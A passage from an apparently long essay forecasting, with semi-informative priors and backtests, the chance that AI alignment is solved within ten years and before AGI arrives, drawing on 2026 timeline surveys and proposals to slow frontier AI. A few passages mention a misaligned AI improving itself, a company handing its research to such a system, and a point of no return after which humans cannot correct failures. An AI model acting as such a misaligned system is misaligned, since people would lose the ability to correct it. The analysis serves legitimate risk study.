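Giving every part the same start date can also distort the result. Anwar and colleagues point out that language models brought challenges that earlier lists did not discuss, so 2000 is too early a start date for those. If the five parts date from 2000, 2008, 2016, 2016 and 2020, the forecast for independent parts rises from 0.17% to 1.6%. The time-invariant rule doesn't suit very young parts, but with a first-trial probability of 1/33, a part that people noticed a year ago has a believable 23% chance of being solved within ten years.

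When parts of a problem must be solved in sequence, work on the later ones may not have started. The 2.2% forecast for two unfinished parts assumes that people have worked on both for 26 years. If work on the second can't begin until the first is finished, there are no years of failure to lower the second's chances, but only the rest of the decade is left to solve it. These two effects nearly cancel, and the forecast is about 2%.

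## Averaging over models and testing them on past cases

The models in the earlier steps give probabilities from almost zero to more than 90% that alignment will be solved in the ten years after 2026. A forecaster who can't choose between them can average their forecasts, weighting each model by how plausible it seems and then adjusting the weights for how well each one predicted the failures so far. Davidson calls such a set of weights a hyperprior. With the weights chosen below, the average is about 11%. Few people have tested methods like this on past cases, and most of the tests are weak.

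### Why the weights have to change

Davidson explains the adjustment with a button whose behavior depends on a secret coin toss. If the coin lands heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a pop, and if it lands tails, each press has a 1% chance. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the probability of heads falls from 50% to 17%, because silence had a 20% chance under heads and a 99% chance under tails. The chance of a pop on the next press is then 14%.

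Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, but then found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two models of a button. In one, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and in the other, no press ever makes a sound. The 50% weight on the second model means there is at least a 50% chance that the first three presses will all be silent. But if the weights stay fixed, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of three silent presses is 0.75³, or 42%. Anyone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against both figures.

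For AGI, Davidson tried equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000. The first gave the 64 years without AGI a probability of 99/163, or 61%, and the second gave them 999/1063, or 94%. The new weight on 1/100 is

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.94) = 39%

which leaves 61% for 1/1000. The two models put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8.9% and 1.5%, so the average falls from 5.2% to 4.4%. The change is larger when one of the models was very optimistic. With equal weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the weight on 1/10 drops from a third to 7.4%, and the average falls from 9.5% to 5.4%.

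Alignment's shorter record has less effect. It shifts the weights from 50% each to 45% on 1/100 and 55% on 1/1000, and lowers the ten-year forecast from 4.2% to 3.9%.

The initial weights should be the ones a forecaster would have chosen before seeing any failures. If a forecaster gives an optimistic model a low initial weight because it predicted a solution by now, and then updates on the lack of a solution, they count the same evidence twice.

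### A full forecast for alignment

The target here is a method that keeps a fixed class of AI system within a maximum failure rate, and the count starts in 2000. The table uses four models from the earlier steps:

| Model | Initial weight | Chance it gave to 26 years without a solution | Weight at the end of 2026 | Ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, first-trial probability 1/300 | 45% | 92% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
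| Research effort growing 30% a year, first-trial probability 1/300 | 45% | 65% | 38.5% | 12% |
| Laplace's rule, calendar years | 5% | 3.7% | 0.2% | 27% |
| No solution exists | 5% | 100% | 6.6% | 0% |
| **Weighted average** | | | | **6.3%** |

The first two models get equal weight because it is unclear whether years or effort better measures how much people have tried to solve a problem. Laplace's rule gets only 5% because it implies even odds of solving a problem in its first year, and few research problems have odds that high. The time-invariant version of the rule can't be included because it assigns zero probability to a problem staying unsolved for any length of time after the start date.

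Without updating, the average would have been 8.1%. Most of the difference comes from Laplace's rule, which loses nearly all of its weight.

The fifth model is a sudden break in the rate of progress. The reasons for expecting one come from events in 2026, so it doesn't belong among weights chosen as if in 2000, and the forecaster should add it afterwards. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a tenfold break has begun, which means a first-trial probability of 1/30 from the end of 2026. The chance of a solution within ten years is then 24% if the break is real, after allowing for the possibility that no solution exists. The full forecast is

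0.75 × 6.3% + 0.25 × 24% = 10.7%

More than half of this comes from the break, which is a judgment about current events and does not depend on how long the problem has been open.

The same calculation needs different inputs for a theory of how to align superintelligence. A first-trial probability of 1/1000, an initial weight of 50% on the problem being impossible and a 10% chance of a threefold break give 1.4%.

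### Which inputs matter most

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others unchanged. The first row also changes the break, because a tenfold break multiplies the forecaster's initial first-trial probability.

| Input | Values tried | Ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 to 1/100 | 4.3% to 19.8% |
| Size of the break | Threefold to thirtyfold | 6.9% to 17.0% |
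| Chance that the break has begun | 0% to 50% | 6.3% to 15.1% |
| Trial | All calendar years to all research effort | 8.2% to 14.2% |
| Initial weight on impossibility | 20% to 0% | 8.6% to 11.5% |
| Start date | 2000 to 2020 | 10.7% to 12.8% |
| Growth in the workforce after 2026 | 0% to 30% a year | 8.9% to 10.7% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 to 1 | 9.2% to 10.7% |
| Initial weight on Laplace's rule | 0% to 20% | 10.7% throughout |

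Davidson also found that the first-trial probability mattered most for AGI. As the last row shows, a forecaster who updates the weights doesn't need to decide how seriously to take Laplace's rule, because the record has already discredited it. With fixed weights, raising the rule's weight from 5% to 20% would have moved the forecast from 12% to 14%.

The ranking depends on the ranges. A 75-fold break, like the one in mathematics, would give 23% and put the size of the break at the top of the ranking. The table also leaves out the number of unfinished parts. If someone were sure that alignment had five independent parts, all still open, their calendar-year forecast would fall almost to zero.

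### What Gott's successes show

Gott tested his rule on the 44 plays running on and off Broadway on 27 May 1993, and on 313 world leaders then in power. Ord reports that 42 of the plays had closed by 2016, all within their 95% intervals. The intervals were correct for 94% of the leaders, assuming that none of the few still in office would stay there past the age of 100.

These are good results, but the intervals were very wide. According to the blog The Genetic Genealogist, *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been running for 24 days and ran for another 765. Gott's rule gave a range of 15 hours to 936 days for the remaining run.

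Such intervals can't distinguish between the two versions of the Lindy rule, because both versions predict that exactly 95% of cases will fall inside the interval. The calculation is 39/40 − 1/40 for the median version and (39/40)² − (1/40)² for the mean version. Yet the median version gives alignment a 28% chance of being solved within ten years, while the mean version gives it a 48% chance.

Ord gives a more general reason why a rule can pass such a test and still forecast badly. Gott calculated from actuarial tables that 96% of people would die within the 95% intervals his method gave them, even though the method is badly wrong for most children and old people. Those errors offset each other across a whole population, so the method is well calibrated (its intervals are right about as often as they should be) but not accurate. A median from a mortality table is just as well calibrated and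 has the smallest average error of any estimate.

To forecast alignment, a forecaster needs the rule to be accurate for problems that are 26 years old. Knowing that the rule's errors would balance out over problems of every age doesn't help much.

A forecast for the World Wide Web shows how much it can help to know more than something's age. In 2007, when the web was about 15 years old, Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* pointed out that Gott's rule implied less than even odds of the web lasting until around 2025, and mockingly invited readers to bet on it. The web's survival hardly counts against a forecast of slightly under 50%, but anyone who used the web in 2007 could have made a better forecast.

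### Two forecasts for P versus NP

In their December 2010 New Scientist forecast, based on 18 solved problems, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland gave P versus NP roughly a 50% chance of being settled by 2024. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41% in 2012 and called the earlier figure rather optimistic but of the right order of magnitude. The blog post *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) raised the question of whether the problem had "outlasted the ability to estimate when". The problem was not solved by the end of 2024 and is still open.

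A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 50% forecast scores 0.25 and the 41% forecast scores 0.17.

The 41% also seems to contain a mistake. Hisano and Sornette don't show their calculation, and they say that the result allows for growth in the number of mathematicians. But their constant rate of 0.01 a year also gives 41% (1 − e^(−0.53)) when applied to the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. If they calculated it that way, they didn't account for the problem still being open in 2012. Starting from 2012, the same rate gives only about a 12% chance of a solution by the end of 2024, for a Brier score of 0.01.

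One miss can only shift the weights on the models. It can't show that any of their forecasts was wrong, since even the highest, 50%, implied an even chance of the actual outcome. A forecaster who began with equal weights on the 50%, 41% and 12% models should now give them weights of 25%, 30% and 45%. If six independent problems with the same forecasts had all stayed open, the odds in favor of the 12% model over the 50% model would be about 30 to 1. Forecasters of research problems rarely get to score six comparable cases, because few people publish dated probabilities and each result can take decades.

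### A rough backtest on the technologies of 1967

Davidson wanted someone to check whether his method would have been well calibrated on a list of things that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest substitute with usable numbers is the list of 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener called very likely by 2000.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reviews how accurate Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were. Eight experts recruited by Albright scored each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45% of the forecasts were rated accurate. Widespread use of computers in business was among the best rated, and human hibernation among the worst. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, and Muehlhauser treats this as how confident they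 were. He does so partly because they gave odds of up to five to one on a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which implies they were more than 83% confident in the main list.

A forecaster in 1967 could have ignored the content of the list and given every item the same probability. With a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success within 33 years is 33/(N − 1 + 33).

| Forecast made in 1967 | Expected successes out of 100 | Brier score, given 45 successes |
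|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 97 | 0.52 |
| Kahn and Wiener, at 92.5% | 92.5 | 0.47 |
| First-trial probability 1/1000 | 3 | 0.42 |
| First-trial probability 1/300 | 10 | 0.37 |
| First-trial probability 1/100 | 25 | 0.29 |
| First-trial probability 1/50 | 40 | 0.25 |

Every semi-informative prior in the table scores better than the two futurists who wrote the list. But every value in Davidson's range for AGI was too pessimistic for this list, and 1/300 did worse than giving everything a 50% chance, which would have scored 0.25. The best-fitting value is about 1/41.

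This result doesn't justify using 1/41 for alignment, because Kahn and Wiener picked innovations they thought were close. One of their best-rated items was multiple uses for lasers, which engineers had already built. Many items were also vague enough that a generous judge could count them as achieved. The backtest does suggest that the method depends on matching the first-trial probability to the kind of goal, and that using one value for every goal works badly.

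Data nearer to Davidson's idea fit his range better, though only loosely. The American predictions that Wise checked dated from 1890 to 1940, so a typical one was about 60 years old when he reported that less than half had come true or were coming true. A first-trial probability of 1/100 would have implied a share of 38%, and 1/300 a share of 17%. Both are below half, so without the exact share we can't determine which probability fits better.

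Some collections of old forecasts score much higher. About 80% of the predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells were at least partly right, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, but people still read Wells's predictions partly because so many came true. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* gives forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 an average accuracy of 0.76. Its forecasts about information technologies were significantly more accurate than those about physical ones, which agrees with Albright's finding for computing. A larger backtest could start from Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a project for Open Philanthropy to verify at least 400 old forecasts.

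### Davidson's AGI forecast after six years

Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 can't be scored for another ten years, but the period since he made it has exposed a weakness in his framework. It treats every year without AGI as a further failure, so the central estimate falls to 4.6% for someone who knows only that AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. A forecaster who followed this rule and ignored other evidence would have grown more skeptical over roughly the same period that AI systems went from writing passable prose to solving famous open problems in mathematics.

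People who did follow the news also expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026.

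Forecasters did better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated the result on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points. Some predictions were too fast, including AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far.

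Davidson's central case assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $1 billion, which already looks too low. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, so they can afford a far more expensive run. When Davidson raised his assumption from $100 million to $100 billion, the version of his forecast that counts computing power rose from 11% to 20%. He had also expected the evidence he left out to lower his near-term figures, but by late 2026 much of it supported raising them.

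Todd's explanation of his own errors applies to the 25% weight on a break in alignment research. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The speed-up lasted, and his forecasts were too slow until he switched to the faster trend at the end of the year. An average over two regimes will usually be wrong whichever one is real, so a forecaster has to change the weights quickly as results come in. But Todd's questions were mostly about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where progress is easy to measure, so his results are a better reason to bring forward a forecast of AGI than to raise the 11% for alignment.

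## Whether alignment is solved before AGI arrives

A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 has little use for a ten-year alignment forecast. If AGI arrives at the end of 2030, the chance that alignment is solved first is 13% under the Lindy rule and 1.2% with a first-trial probability of 1/300. A solution counts here only if it works on the first AGI, so a method that works only on models like those of 2026 would not count.

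### Two unsolved problems of different ages

Let f(t) be the probability density of a solution to alignment t years from now, and let S_G(t) be the chance that AGI is still absent then. If the two dates are independent,

P(alignment first) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) · S_G(t) dt

The probability that alignment is solved before AGI arrives is the sum, over every possible date, of the chance that alignment is solved on that date multiplied by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then.

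Suppose the forecaster knows only the two ages, a for alignment and b for AGI. Under the time-invariant rule the survival functions are a/(a + t) and b/(b + t), and the density for alignment is a/(a + t)². Writing r for b/a and u for t/a turns the integral into

∫₀^∞ r / ((1 + u)²(r + u)) du

The integrand splits into two parts. One is r/(r − 1) times 1/(1 + u)², which integrates to r/(r − 1). The other is r/(r − 1)² times 1/(r + u) − 1/(1 + u), which integrates to −r ln(r)/(r − 1)². So

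P(alignment first) = r/(r − 1) − r ln(r)/(r − 1)²

If the ages are equal, the limit is one half. At the end of 2026, alignment is 26 years old and AGI, dated from 1956, is 70, so r is 2.69. This gives a 66% chance that alignment is solved first. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 for both problems, a is 299 + 26 and b is 299 + 70, so r is 1.14 and the chance falls to 52%.

The 66% chance that alignment is solved first comes entirely from alignment being the younger problem. Dating AGI from 2000, which Davidson also considered, lowers the chance to 50%, while dating alignment from 2016 raises it to 79%. Neither change reflects new information about how hard either problem is. The calculation also gives AGI only a 12.5% chance of arriving in the next ten years and a median arrival date at the end of 2096. Anyone who has followed AI since 2021 has better evidence about when AGI will arrive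 than how long the problem has been open, so the AGI half of the calculation needs replacing.

### Forecasts of AGI in 2026

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of AI experts | April–May 2026 | 80% chance of AGI before 2100; if it comes, median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | 80% chance before 2100; if it comes, median 2047 |
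| Metaculus community | February 2026 | Median 2031, with a 25% chance by 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, if nobody deliberately slows down |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Under its definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The Metaculus figures come from a newsletter, *AGI Timelines*. The last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), whose group also wrote AI 2027.

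Some of the gap between 2050 and 2027 comes from definitions, but most of it is real disagreement. The panel's dates may be too late. Its median expert thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

The AI Futures Project's dates may be too early, and they have changed quickly. In August its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported little change. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a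 company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that slightly under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

Forecasters have also changed direction before. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Metaculus and several well-known forecasters moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that survey answers depend heavily on wording, and that no expert can have a track record on AGI itself. Basing a plan on any one of these dates would be a mistake.

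The next table keeps the two alignment forecasts and changes the one for AGI:

| AGI forecast | Lindy rule for alignment | First-trial probability 1/300 for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 51% | 10% |
| Same chance every year, with even odds by the end of 2030 | 16% | 1.7% |
| Certain at the end of 2030 | 13% | 1.2% |
| Certain at the end of 2027 | 3.7% | 0.3% |

If AGI arrives on a fixed date, the integral is the chance that alignment is solved by then. For a date four years away, that chance is 4/(26 + 4) under the Lindy rule and 4/(299 + 26 + 4) at 1/300. In the expert row, the panel's probability is spread evenly between its stated dates, and only solutions found by 2100 count.

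The weighted average of models that gave a 10.7% chance of solving alignment within ten years gives 4.8% within four. This is probably too high, because the models' inputs were chosen for a fixed class of system that might not include AGI. An input of 1/1000, which suits a harder target, gives a four-year chance of 0.4%.

A forecaster who can't choose between the AGI forecasts can average the results. Giving equal weight to the expert panel's forecast and to even odds of AGI by 2030 yields a 34% chance that alignment is solved before AGI under the Lindy rule, and a 5.8% chance at 1/300. Nearly all of the 5.8% comes from the possibility that the panel is right and AGI is decades away.

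### When the two dates are linked

Multiplying f(t) by S_G(t) assumes that the two dates are independent. That is clearly false, but some of the links between them would raise the resulting probability and others would lower it.

AI labor speeds up both alignment research and AGI research, and an equal speedup would not change which finishes first. But the recent AGI forecasts already include AI's help with AI research, while a count of calendar years for alignment doesn't. If alignment research also moves 1.7 times as fast, four years count as 6.8, and the chances of solving alignment first rise from 13% to 21% and from 1.2% to 2.0%. Alignment research may speed up much less than that if AI speeds up only work that is easy to measure.

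The date when alignment is solved and the date when AGI arrives are probably not independent. More than half of the 10.7% came from a one-in-four chance of a sudden break, in which AI has begun to transform alignment research, and AGI would probably arrive soonest in that same case. If AGI comes in two years with the break and in ten without it, the chance that alignment is solved first is 6.2%. Using the same probabilities but treating the two dates as independent would give 8.6%, because some of the fast alignment research would be paired with a slow arrival of AGI.

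Some alignment work may need systems that don't exist yet. If researchers can learn how to align AGI only by studying something close to it, useful research can't begin until such systems appear. If they appear one year before AGI, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 0.3% chance of solving alignment in time, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050. If they appear five years before, the chance is 1.6%. The Lindy rule gives no sensible answer here because there are no years of failure to count.

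Unsolved alignment could also delay AGI. Brendan Halstead suggests in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that alignment and sound judgment may be the bottleneck for AI systems that replace human programmers. If there were a 5% chance that nobody could build AGI without first solving alignment, the 1.2% would become 6.2%. But a company could probably build a very productive AI programmer with much less than a full solution to alignment, so 5% may be too high.

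### After AGI

The deadline used so far is AGI's arrival, but the real deadline is when people can no longer correct a failure. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date of a given capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. If AGI arrives at the end of 2030 and the point of no return comes a year later, the window is five years and the chances of solving alignment in time are 16% and 1.5%. That point could also come earlier, if a company hands its research to a misaligned system that isn't yet AGI. With a three-year window, the chances are 10% and 0.9%.

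AGI might also finish the work. Let P be the chance that alignment comes first, and let h be the chance that, if it doesn't, AI systems find a solution before the point of no return. Then

P(solved in time) = P + (1 − P) · h

If P is 1.2% and h is 10%, the total is 11%. If h is 50%, it is 51%. In both cases the total depends almost entirely on h, which can't be estimated from the age of the problem. One way to think about h is to compare two hazard rates after AGI, one for a solution and one for an irreversible failure. If the solution rate is half the failure rate, h is one third.

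Disagreement about whether to automate alignment research is largely disagreement about h. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and that using a misaligned one to improve itself would leave people in an extremely bad position. This implies a low h. Someone who thinks h is high would expect the first such systems to be honest enough, or easy enough to check, that their alignment work would be usable.

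### What a slowdown would change

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*), and the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

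Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. The table adds this and some longer delays to an AGI date at the end of 2030:

| Slowdown | Delay to AGI | Lindy rule | First-trial probability 1/300 | Weighted average of models |
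|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Six waits of 14 days | 12 weeks | 14% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Six waits of 90 days | 1.5 years | 17% | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| Half speed from 2027 | 4 years | 24% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| Ten-year pause | 10 years | 35% | 4.1% | 14% |

The delays from waiting are upper limits, because a company can keep using its previous model in the meantime and a voluntary rule at one company doesn't bind its competitors. But Anthropic's rule restricts only capability research, so alignment researchers could use each new model first. Slowing both kinds of research equally wouldn't change the odds that alignment is solved before AGI arrives.

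The half-speed row shows roughly the largest slowdown that one of OpenAI's ideas might achieve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that openly released models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. The 95% interval was 35% to 75% of the overall rate, which would stretch four years to between 5.3 and 11.4. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

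Another part of Pachocki's proposal may matter more. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This would delay AGI for as long as the safety research took. If there were a 10% chance that such a rule held until someone solved alignment, the 1.2% chance of solving it before AGI would rise to about 11%, more than a ten-year pause would achieve. But companies would have to keep to the rule despite competition for as long as the work took, and a milestone in monitoring could be much easier to reach than a solution to alignment.

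An extra year before AGI raises the chance of solving alignment in time by fewer percentage points if alignment is very hard. Going from four years to five adds about 2.8 points under the Lindy rule, but only 0.3 points if the yearly chance of a solution is 1/300. If people favor a long pause because they think alignment is hard, the pause would therefore have to be very long, or improve the research as well as give it more time, to make much difference.

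### Quick and slow research programs

A funder comparing two research programs needs S_G, the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by the time each one delivers. Imagine a quick program with a 2% chance of producing a solution in two years, and a slow one with a 10% chance in 15 years. Both success rates are invented. The chance that each succeeds before AGI is:

| AGI forecast | Quick program | Slow program |
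|---|---|---|
| Same chance every year, with even odds by the end of 2030 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Expert panel | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Half the weight on each | 1.7% | 4.2% |

The quick program is better if AGI is probably close, but the slow one is better once the funder gives the expert panel's forecast more than about 11% of the weight. An early median date for AGI therefore doesn't rule out slow work, which can still be useful if AGI arrives later than that date. Mowshowitz similarly says that any plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

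Different success rates could easily reverse the answer, and the calculation can't supply those rates. It uses a problem's age to estimate the whole field's chance of solving it, but a funder needs to know how much one more program would add. The calculation also can't show whether AI labor would shorten the 15 years. A program that is slow because it needs a lot of coding might finish in three years, while one that has to observe how systems behave over several years might not speed up at all. If AI systems end up doing the remaining work, an unfinished slow program could still help by giving them a precise problem to solve or giving people a way to check the answer.
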